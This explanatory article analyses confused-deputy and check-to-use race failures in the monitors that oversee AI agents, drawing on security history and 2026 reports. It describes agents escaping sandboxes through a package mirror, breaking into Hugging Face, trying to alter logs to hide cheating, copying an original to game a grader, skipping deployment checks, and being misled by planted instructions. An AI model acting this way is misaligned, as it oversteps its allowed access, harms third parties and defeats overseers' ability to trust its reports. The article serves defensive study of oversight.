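# Confused deputy and time-of-check to time-of-use failures in the oversight of AI agents

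## What monitors of AI agents read, and who can write it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a file editor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that agents act faster than their human overseers can follow. Other software therefore does much of the oversight. A monitor is any person, model or program that judges the agent, whether by approving an action, reading the log of a run or grading the finished work. Monitors work from text and files that the agent can often write or change.

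Two kinds of failure follow, the confused deputy and the check-to-use race, usually abbreviated to TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Security engineers knew about both long before language models existed, and the main remedies are also old. A monitor can judge a snapshot, which is a copy that no one can change. It can track provenance, meaning who or what produced each piece of data. Builders can also put the monitor in a separate trust domain, out of the agent's reach.

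### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. A separate program has to send it a request, read the reply, carry out any action the reply specifies and send back the result, repeating these steps until the work is done. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program by its usual name, the harness. A tool call is the part of a reply that specifies one action for the harness to carry out.

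Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test of a function that reads dates. The model first replies with a tool call to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns the error message. Further calls search for the function, open its file, edit it and run the tests again. The model then writes a short report that the test now passes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a page in the manual for its coding agent, describes nearly the same sequence. The model contributes only text throughout, and its reply, in Joshi's words, "is a request, not a decision".

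The effect of the request depends on authority, which is what a component is allowed to do, regardless of who asked. The harness usually has the developer's authority. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run in the same terminal, subject to its permission rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has less authority by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system's default restrictions let Codex's commands write only inside the current workspace and block network access.

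A trust domain is a set of components that can write to one another's state, so anyone who distrusts one of them has to distrust them all. Claude Code, for instance, saves each session as a plain text file in the developer's home directory. If the agent's commands run with the developer's full rights and no sandbox (limits the operating system places on what a program can access) keeps them away from that file, the agent, the harness and the transcript share one trust domain, and the transcript deserves no more trust than the agent.

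### Gate, reviewer and grader

Three monitors oversee the date-function job.

The gate judges each shell command before the harness runs it. Until recently the gate was usually the developer, clicking "approve", and this works badly. Developers approve 97% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier model blocked 89% of the same commands. Real developers may take more care because they are working on their own code, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic made the classifier the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026.

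Despite its name, OpenAI's Auto-review is also a gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses the main agent's requests to step outside its sandbox. Neither company's gate checks every action. Claude Code allows edits to project files without consulting the classifier because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the developer can review them later through version control. Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, which made up 9,280 of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample the paper gives from OpenAI's internal use.

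The reviewer is a model that reads the transcript after the run ends and flags anything improper. It sees only the record, meaning the log or transcript the harness keeps, not the events themselves.

The grader is an ordinary program that runs the project's tests on the finished files and passes or fails the work. Agents often run the same tests as they work, and Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code recommends this because otherwise only the agent decides when it has finished. But the tests are also files in the project the agent has been editing, so the agent may be able to change them.

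The table lists what the three monitors, and the harness around them, have to go on in this example.

| Input | Who can write it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | The developer; for a helper agent, the agent that started it | Gate, reviewer | Before each command; after the run |
| Proposed command | The agent | Gate, reviewer | Before the command runs; after the run |
| Project files, including tests | The developer, colleagues, authors of downloaded code, the agent | Agent, grader | During the run; after the run |
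| Settings | The developer and administrators; the agent too, if the file is within its reach | Harness, gate | At start-up; before each command |
| Transcript | The harness, which copies in text from the agent and its tools; any program with write access to the file | Reviewer | After the run |
| Test output | The test program, which executes code that the agent has edited | Agent, reviewer, grader | During the run; after the run |
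| Final report | The agent | Developer, reviewer | After the run |

An agent appears, directly or indirectly, in every row. Even the user request sometimes comes from an agent. When one agent delegates part of a job to a helper, the helper receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the task is handed over, while the task can still be recognised as an agent's choice.

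The settings row varies most between products. Codex makes its own configuration folder and the project's version history read-only by default, even though the agent may write to the rest of the folder that contains them. Claude Code lets an organisation's administrators install managed settings that user and project settings cannot override. Joshi tested one home-built harness against thirty design rules and found that it kept standing permissions out of the model's reach but broke the rule that outside text should be marked off as data when it reaches the model.

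### Whose authority, and at what time

A confused deputy is a component that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it, because it cannot tell whose authority applies. The standard example is a compiler that overwrote a billing file its user had no right to change. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the idea to four conditions: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request.

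Most writing on agents treats the agent as the deputy. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), for example, a user without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with access provides them. In the oversight of agents, it is often the agent that makes the request, perhaps without knowing it, and the harness or the monitor that acts as the deputy.

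A check-to-use race is a failure in which a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it. The check may have been correct when the program made it. Reid and colleagues describe a version that doesn't involve files, in which an agent commits its organisation to a transaction because the system confirmed the agent's authority only at the start of the workflow.

The table helps to distinguish confused deputies from time-of-check to time-of-use races, which are easy to mix up. Readers can spot a confused deputy by comparing who writes an input with who reads it. For example, the agent can write the test files, and the grader executes them. If the grader's machine holds a password for the company's release server, the agent's code now runs with access that the agent never had, even if nothing changes between check and use. Readers can spot a race from the column of times.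 For example, the gate approves a command that runs a script in the project, and the harness runs the command a little later. If anything has rewritten the script in between, the gate approved something other than what ran, even if nobody gained any authority by it.

The two failures need different fixes. Freezing the project before grading prevents races over its files, but the confused deputy problem remains because the grader would still run the frozen tests with access to the same password. Removing the password fixes that problem but doesn't prevent the races.

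### Monitors that text can persuade

A monitor can also reach the wrong verdict because something it read misled it, even when its authority is correctly set up and the files it checked stay unchanged. The agent's final report is the obvious place for misleading text. The agent can easily write that the developer had agreed to delete a troublesome test, and a reviewer that takes this at face value will pass the run.

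Anthropic designed its gate around this problem. Before the classifier sees a session, the harness removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also saw the prose and results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. OpenAI's experience is similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers, the people and programs that attack the system to test it, found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of monitor to give firm guarantees.

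### Why the agent need not be hostile

Most of these concerns are not about scheming agents. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and malice on the agent's part comes last.

The first cause is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. In the date example, an overeager agent might loosen the test until it passes. The second cause is honest error, as when the agent mistakes a shared configuration file for a private one and edits it. The third is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them. In the date example, the instructions could be in a comment in a downloaded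 date library. The fourth is misalignment, the only cause that involves an agent with a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

The distinction hardly matters for the grader, which receives an altered test file whichever of these produced it. It matters more for defence. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's August figures, separates accidental damage from planted instructions and worries more about the instructions. That seems right, since an outsider, unlike an accident, can study a defence and adapt to it. A misaligned agent could in principle do the same, and Trębacz and colleagues say outright that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intent.

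### Agent runtimes and operating systems

Operating systems have had a similar problem since people first shared computers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the parts of an agent system to those of an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user. The agent runtime, which is roughly the harness, corresponds to the kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may do. Tools correspond to system calls, which ordinary programs use to request services from the kernel. The model's context corresponds to memory, and files correspond to storage.

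An operating system's kernel does not rely on well-behaved users, because it enforces its rules from a place that user programs cannot write to. Many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined lack this separation, because the model, the agent's core, its tools, its memory and its file access all sit in one "application-level trust domain". The researchers tried sixteen attacks on four open-source agents of the OpenClaw type, which are general-purpose assistants that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of up to three tries. All sixteen attacks worked against OpenClaw itself, and seven worked against IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main aim. Tampering with the log worked against three of the four agents, and changing the agent's own configuration worked against two.

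The team recorded events from the test machine's kernel to decide whether an attack had worked, rather than relying on the agent's reply. They reset the machine to a snapshot before each run. The kernel probe is an example of a second writer, a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events.

Pirch and colleagues found that only five of the sixteen attacks succeeded against OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 when they did not adapt the attacks, although they conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. Both attacks on OpenClaw's logs were among the five. The study also excludes coding agents, on the grounds that their makers control the environment more tightly, so its success rates are weak evidence about the date example. Codex's default sandbox, which the operating system enforces, is already the kind of floor Pirch and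 colleagues want.

The comparison is imperfect. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but no current model reliably separates the instructions in its context from the data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds three differences relevant to confused deputies. Authority passes along a chain of people, operators, helper agents and services instead of staying within one machine. A hostile request arrives hidden in a document or an email, whereas an operating system would receive an explicit call. And the component that decides is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, so a gate built from a language model may approve a request it refused earlier.

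## Confused deputies: trusted components that act for an agent

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the accident.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare had adapted it to collect statistics about which features of the language people used and write them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which also contained the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

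A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The code that produced the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler writes a file.

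The obvious patches don't work. Refusing names in other directories would block customers who have good reasons to send output there. Refusing names in SYSX could block customers with legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist yet when the programmers wrote this code. Refusing the name BILL would mean updating the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Changing the operating system's rules didn't work either, because each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

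Tymshare repaired the system by adding a call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A compiler that chose the customer's authority for the debugging output would have failed to open BILL, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. Hardy concluded that the underlying problem was a program serving two masters. The compiler should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but before the repair it had no way to tell the operating system which applied.

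### The formal definition

*Proof-of-Continuity* puts the four conditions for a confused deputy in symbols. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that p has. For a requester U and a deputy D:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends D a request
4. as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r)

At Tymshare the pair was (write, BILL). Read literally, the conditions also fit (write, STAT), because customers had no right to write to the statistics file, yet running the compiler updated it, as the company wanted. The same problem arises with any useful service, since it does something for people that they can't do themselves. *Proof-of-Continuity* avoids this problem by letting a requester's privileges include operations it is entitled to cause, as well as those it may perform directly. The customer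 was entitled to cause an update to STAT but not to BILL. This makes the definition sound, but most of the work of applying it to AI agents is deciding what each requester is entitled to cause.

### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system's permissions can be represented as a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, where each cell lists what that user or program may do with that file. The system can store each column with its file, as an access list, or each row with its program, as a capability list. Each entry in a capability list, called a capability, is an unforgeable reference to one resource that also carries the permission to use it.

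*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues that the two methods aren't equivalent, though many people have thought they were because both store the same table. Its reason is that the table doesn't record how a program specifies which file it wants. With access lists, the program gives a name from a shared namespace, and the system separately looks up whether the program may use that file. Knowing a name requires no permission. With the kind of capability the paper defends, a program refers to a file by using a capability for it, so it can't designate a file it has no permission to use.

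They also introduce the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for worthy visitors. Unix opens files this way, and so did Tymshare's system. When the compiler requested BILL, the system searched for any authority that would allow it.

In a capability system, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability for a file the customer can write to. The compiler uses the first to write the statistics and the second to write the output, so it needs no file names or checks. The customer can't pass it a capability for BILL because they don't have one. This removes the ambiguity because the system never takes a bare name and searches for an authority to match it.

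Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be kept from spreading freely, and can be taken back, if a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has access to. They say critics who have long claimed otherwise are right only about a weaker design, in which the holder can copy a capability like a metal key and give it to anyone. An owner who may want to withdraw access hands out a reference to a go-between and later makes the go-between stop forwarding requests.

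The weaker design matters here because most of the access tokens and passwords that agents use are keys of this sort. A program with several keys still has to choose which one to use for each resource, and if it tries them all until one works, it can be confused in the same way as the compiler. *Proof-of-Continuity* includes a theorem that confused deputies remain possible wherever a program may use any credential it has, regardless of whose request it is serving.

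Hardy's group later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on capabilities and reported that its systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. This warning is probably relevant to agent developers, since most of them are adding controls to ordinary operating systems and web services.

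### Monitors as deputies

A gate can approve a command, a grader can award a pass, and a release program can publish finished code. The agent cannot do any of these things itself, but it often supplies the name of the item the monitor is supposed to judge.

In its final report, the agent that fixed the date function names the version of the code that contains the fix. Suppose the grader tests whatever is in the project folder, and the release program then publishes the version named in the report. If the two differ, the company ships a version that the agent chose and nobody judged. An agent with two working copies could cause this by mistake.

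Or suppose the grader writes its score to a location specified in the project's settings, which the agent can edit. As with the compiler and BILL, the grader has authority over the score files, but the agent chooses the name of the file it writes to.

In both cases the remedy follows from Hardy's. The harness, rather than the agent, should give the grader one reference to the files under judgement and another to the place for the score. It should then give the release program a reference to the same files that the grader approved. The agent can still write what it likes in its report, because neither the grader nor the release program uses names from the report to decide what to read, write or release.

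OpenAI found a related case in 2026 when it reviewed old training runs. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send test inputs to a service that ran the original and showed the outputs. A flaw in the setup let the agent place files in the environment where the original was stored. The agent obtained the original and submitted an exact copy, and training rewarded it. The testing service looks like a confused deputy, since it had access to the original and exposed it to an agent that didn't. The grader failed to distinguish a copy from a reconstruction, which is a different error because it involved no mistake about the grader's own authority.

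### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit of the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent can call. None of them, by default, checks whether a particular call is allowed, given the values the model has filled in. (The "capability" in the title means a tool on the agent's menu, which is nearly the opposite of what Hardy meant by the word.)

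An agent might handle a shop's payments and have a tool for changing the account that receives the shop's money. If someone sends the shop an email with a hidden instruction to change that account, the model might comply. The framework can check that the tool exists and that the account number is in the right format, but it doesn't check that the account belongs to the shop. Mellafe Zuvic passed such a call through LangChain's normal machinery to a simulated shop, and the account changed.

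The audit covers only the default settings. A developer can add an approval step to any of these frameworks, and Stripe offers restricted keys that limit what an agent can reach. The company's servers may also make checks that don't appear in the public code.

How much the gap matters depends on how often models make such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the planted instruction as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. Rates varied a lot between individual models. One flagship model never attempted the action, while some others did so often.

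The paper's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It refuses any call to a tool that the operator's policy doesn't list, any value outside the approved set and any payment above a ceiling. To prevent repeated payments, it also refuses calls that lack a required one-time identifier, and it treats every error as a refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal. The prepared attempts also exposed a bug in an early version, which let through an "amount" that wasn't a number. The tool's own author ran these tests, with only ten legitimate calls to check for excessive refusals, so they are stronger evidence that the idea works than that the program is ready.

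ScopeGate requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and this requirement applies directly to monitors. If the agent that proposes a payment can also add accounts to the approved list, passing the check doesn't show that the payment is authorized. The same problem arises when a coding agent can edit the settings of the gate that checks it.

Approved values work well for bank accounts but much less well for shell commands, because nobody can list in advance every command a programmer might reasonably run. This is one reason the gates of coding agents use a language model to judge individual commands.

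### Authority handed from agent to agent

Delegation makes the problem worse. *Authorization Architectures* describes a chain of authority that ends with a tool receiving a valid credential. The credential identifies the calling account, but the tool usually can't determine whose request led to the call or what that person allowed. A helper may lack this information too, since its instructions look like a user's request.

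*Proof-of-Continuity* proposes that each step's privileges be a subset of the previous step's. For example, a developer's request to fix the date function might cover only reading and editing one module. No later helper could then publish a release when acting on that request, even if the helper's own account had the right to publish. The paper proves that this rules out confused deputies, provided nobody can forge the link between one step and the next. It leaves the question of how to build that link to other work.

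*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a system built on similar principles. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent gives the formatting to a helper. A malicious clause in the contract tells whoever reads it to send the secret terms to an outside address. The helper might send them, if it has a tool that can reach the address. It might create another helper with more access than its own. Or it might keep working after the user has cancelled the job, because its access is still active.

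DelegateGuard gives each agent a grant that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations and destinations it allows, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A helper's grant can be narrower than its parent's in any of these respects but never wider. Cancelling a grant also cancels everything that descends from it. A program outside the model checks each action against the grant in one or two microseconds.

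Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote five office workflows and attacked each in several ways. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, followed the planted instructions in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked every resulting action. The researchers note that any correct implementation would have done so, because each action required something the grant didn't include. In a more informative test, they compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences by running complete workflows with scripted agents, 45 under attack and 45 without for each defence.

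| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules about which data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard was no better than a fixed list at preventing leaks. In ten separate tests, a helper either acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten actions, while the list allowed them all. Capabilities therefore helped here only with cancellation and control over particular data, and a developer who needs neither might do just as well with the list.

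The remaining leaks all came from the code-review workflow, whose legitimate output is a public comment, and the paper proves that no monitor of this type can prevent them without looking at content. The system's protection also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one convenient outside destination to that grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for oversight. An enforcement program can work perfectly and still carry out a bad grant, so somebody has to review the grants.

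### OpenAI's package mirror

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, after outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings.

The agents needed software packages but had no direct access to the internet, so OpenAI ran a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies. The mirror used JFrog's Artifactory software. It could reach the internet on the agents' behalf, and many of the test and training jobs shared one set of credentials for it.

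On May 8 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get the mirror to fetch the files, failed, and left a file on the mirror in the process. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, deliberately left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own, and the mirror became a message board. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using information from the board.

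OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Around May 26, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into the network. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. By then the agents had administrator rights on the mirror. They used it so heavily that it went down on July 4, and the next day responders found the intrusion and took the mirror offline. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used, removed the shared credentials from new jobs and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the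 message board or its significance.

The agents were back on the internet on July 8. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test, and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until July 20, after another alert.

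That alert came from activity inside OpenAI, where agents had also spread. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The models also sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

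The agents' only goal seems to have been to get test answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its products have, to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of the damage, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released product would behave this way.

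### Which parts were confused deputies

| What happened | Confused deputy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left one another notes on the mirror | No | Their shared credentials already allowed them to write there |
| The mirror contacted outside addresses for agents | Yes | The mirror had internet access, the agents lacked it, and they chose the addresses |
| Agents became administrators of the mirror | No, a software flaw | The mirror accepted credentials and ran code that it should have rejected |
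| The mirror stored an outside file under a trusted name | Largely | Only the mirror could decide what the trusted name referred to, and it did so at an agent's request |
| Agents logged in with leaked Hugging Face credentials | No | The agents used the credentials themselves, without a deputy |
| A Hugging Face server disclosed one of its own files | Yes | A dataset from an agent referred to the file, and the server opened it with its own access |
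| Agents took control of the machines underneath | Mostly software flaws | They exploited bugs and used stolen credentials |

The Hugging Face file is the case most like Tymshare. In both, an outsider supplied a reference to a file, and a server with access to that file opened it. The trusted name matters for oversight because the agent was trying to get the test to run a program it had chosen instead of the intended target. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the substitute.

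Some of these judgements are debatable. An agent that becomes an administrator through a flawed server meets all four formal conditions, as would almost anyone who exploits a bug in a privileged program. A more useful test is what would fix the problem. If a server fails to reject bad credentials, a patch fixes it. A patch to the mirror's outside requests closed one route, but the mirror still had internet access and took requests from agents, who found another route within days. In this respect, the repairs of early July were much like the checks on file names that Hardy rejected. OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from this research environment.

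Capabilities alone wouldn't have prevented the incident, because once the agents could run code on the mirror, they had whatever access it had, and careful naming no longer made any difference. Restricting the mirror to a few package sources would have made it far less useful to the agents as a deputy, and would also have limited what they could reach by running code on it.

### What OpenAI changed

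OpenAI's plan covers the mirror and anything agents might use in its place. Risky jobs must now run inside virtual machines, with independent network limits around the sandbox and the larger cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out. Agents and compromised services should also be unable to change their own network limits.

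The plan also expands monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI built the monitors and already knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that detection wasn't the only thing missing.

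In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are a good reason not to rely on any single barrier.

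OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, combines containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. According to a Japanese news report on the announcement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop is probably more important, since in June the on-call staff had an alert and let the test continue.

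## Check-to-use races: state that changes after it is checked

A check-to-use race can happen only when a program or person checks something and uses it later, and someone else can change it in between. Unlike a confused deputy, it depends on that change.

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) identifies two conditions that an attacker needs to exploit a check-to-use race. The programming condition is that the program leaves an interval between check and use. The environmental condition is that another party can invalidate, during that interval, what the check established. A programmer can look for the programming condition in the source code, but the environmental condition depends on the machine, so the same program can be safe on one computer and unsafe on another. A defender can prevent the attack by removing either condition.

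A check also has to come before the use, and its result has to be able to stop the action. Agents sometimes get this wrong. In one run from *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of how safely agents behave in shared workspaces, a user told Claude Opus 5 to use a ready-made program. The agent sent the commands to run and inspect the program in the same message, so its warning came after the program had run. In another run, GPT-6 Astra ran a program after failing to read it. These aren't races, since nothing changed.

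### A file name and the file behind it

The classic race involves a Unix program that runs with an administrator's rights on behalf of ordinary users. Suppose it saves data to a file the user names. It shouldn't write anywhere the user couldn't, so it first checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the file with that name. If so, it opens the file with that name and writes.

This is a reasonable attempt to avoid becoming a confused deputy, and it's more than Tymshare's compiler did. But the operating system looks up the name twice. If someone points the name at a different file between the lookups, the program writes to a file it never checked.

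Bishop and Dilger trace the problem to the two ways in which a Unix program can refer to a file. A path name lists the directories that lead to the file, and the system follows it from the beginning each time the program uses it. A file descriptor is a number the system assigns when the program opens a file, and it stays attached to that file even if someone reuses the name. If the program uses the path name again after checking the file, someone may be able to substitute another file. Opening the file first and then doing all the checking and writing through the descriptor prevents this.

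They also work out when an untrusted user could make the substitution. Let w(x) be true if such a user can change what x refers to during the interval. For a file f inside a series of directories d₁ to dₙ,

w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f)

where ∨ means "or". One unprotected directory anywhere in the path is enough, however well the administrator has protected the file itself. This applies to coding agents too. Making a test file read-only achieves little if the agent can replace the folder that contains it.

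A file descriptor fixes which file the program uses, but the file's contents can still change. If the program reads the file instead of overwriting it, an attacker who can edit the contents doesn't need to switch files.

These flaws are hard to find. Bishop and Dilger prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it contains one that an attacker could exploit. Their prototype scanner flagged 24 suspicious intervals in sendmail, a widely used mail program, and they found by hand that five were real. Nine years later, Wei and Pu's *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (2005) listed 224 pairs of file system calls that could produce a race and reported new cases in common utilities.

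### Monitors of system calls

Security researchers met the same problem when they built monitors that intercept an ordinary program's system calls and can refuse dangerous ones, such as a request to open a protected file. Such a monitor is very similar to a gate that judges an agent's commands.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from building one such monitor, Janus. When a program under Janus tried to open a file, a small addition to the kernel paused the program and passed the request to a separate process, which checked it against a policy and replied "allow" or "deny". If the reply was "allow", the kernel then carried out the call.

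Janus would approve an operation whose meaning depended on state that other processes could change. If one of them changed it after Janus replied but before the kernel ran the call, the kernel would perform an operation that Janus had never approved. Pausing the program that made the request didn't prevent this, because other parts of the same application could still be running.

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) explains the most common form. Short arguments, such as numbers, are passed in the call itself, and the kernel copies them at once. Longer ones, such as file names and network addresses, stay in the program's memory, and the call contains only their location. The monitor reads the name from that location, and the kernel later reads it again. If the program changes the name between the two reads, the monitor approves one file and the kernel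 opens another.

Watson bypassed all three monitoring systems he tried. One came with 23 ready-made policies for Unix, 16 of which had at least one flaw of this kind. Some of these policies only logged what programs did, and the logged action could differ from the one the kernel performed.

The fix is to read the argument only once. Janus's addition to the kernel copied each long argument into the kernel's own memory as soon as it intercepted the call. The monitor checked this copy and the kernel acted on the same copy, which the program couldn't write to. The copying took up about a quarter of the addition's code, which totaled fewer than 2,000 lines.

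Watson warns that copying protects only against changed values. A file name in protected memory will stay the same, but it may come to refer to a different file, so the race that Bishop and Dilger described remains. To prevent this too, the check has to happen inside the kernel, at the point of use, while a lock makes other programs wait. By 2007 several operating systems, including FreeBSD and Linux, already had frameworks for placing security checks there.

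Linux also offers a more limited filter that avoids the first problem by design. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, these filters can't follow a pointer into a program's memory, so they check only the values passed directly in the call. The drawback is that they can't base decisions on file names.

Janus also had a slower version of this problem, because it kept its own record of each network connection's type and a program could make that record wrong. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel's solution was to query the kernel each time, and he advises against duplicating any state that the operating system already keeps. A monitor takes the same risk if it relies on its own record of which files an agent has changed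 instead of checking the files.

### The chance of an accidental change

Not every race has an attacker. A colleague might save a file, or a second agent might update a shared setting, while a monitor is still considering the first agent's request. If such changes arrive at random at an average rate r, and the delay between check and use is d, the chance that at least one arrives during the delay is

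1 − exp(−rd)

With one change a minute and a six-second review, rd is 0.1 and the chance of a change during the review is about 9.5%. Cutting the review to 0.6 seconds reduces the chance to about 1%. But agents take many actions, and over a hundred 0.6-second reviews, the chance of a change during at least one of them is about 63%.

A six-second delay is realistic for an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click on ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

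The rate should include only changes that would have altered the verdict. If one change in five would have, the six-second review has about a 2% chance of going wrong. The rate should also cover only the time when the agent is working, because an average over the whole day would include the night, when nobody is editing.

Some systems reject any check older than a set limit. This helps by capping d, but the state can still change within that limit. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of an operator who pauses a production line one millisecond after a controller has decided what to do next, which makes the controller's information wrong even though it is very recent.

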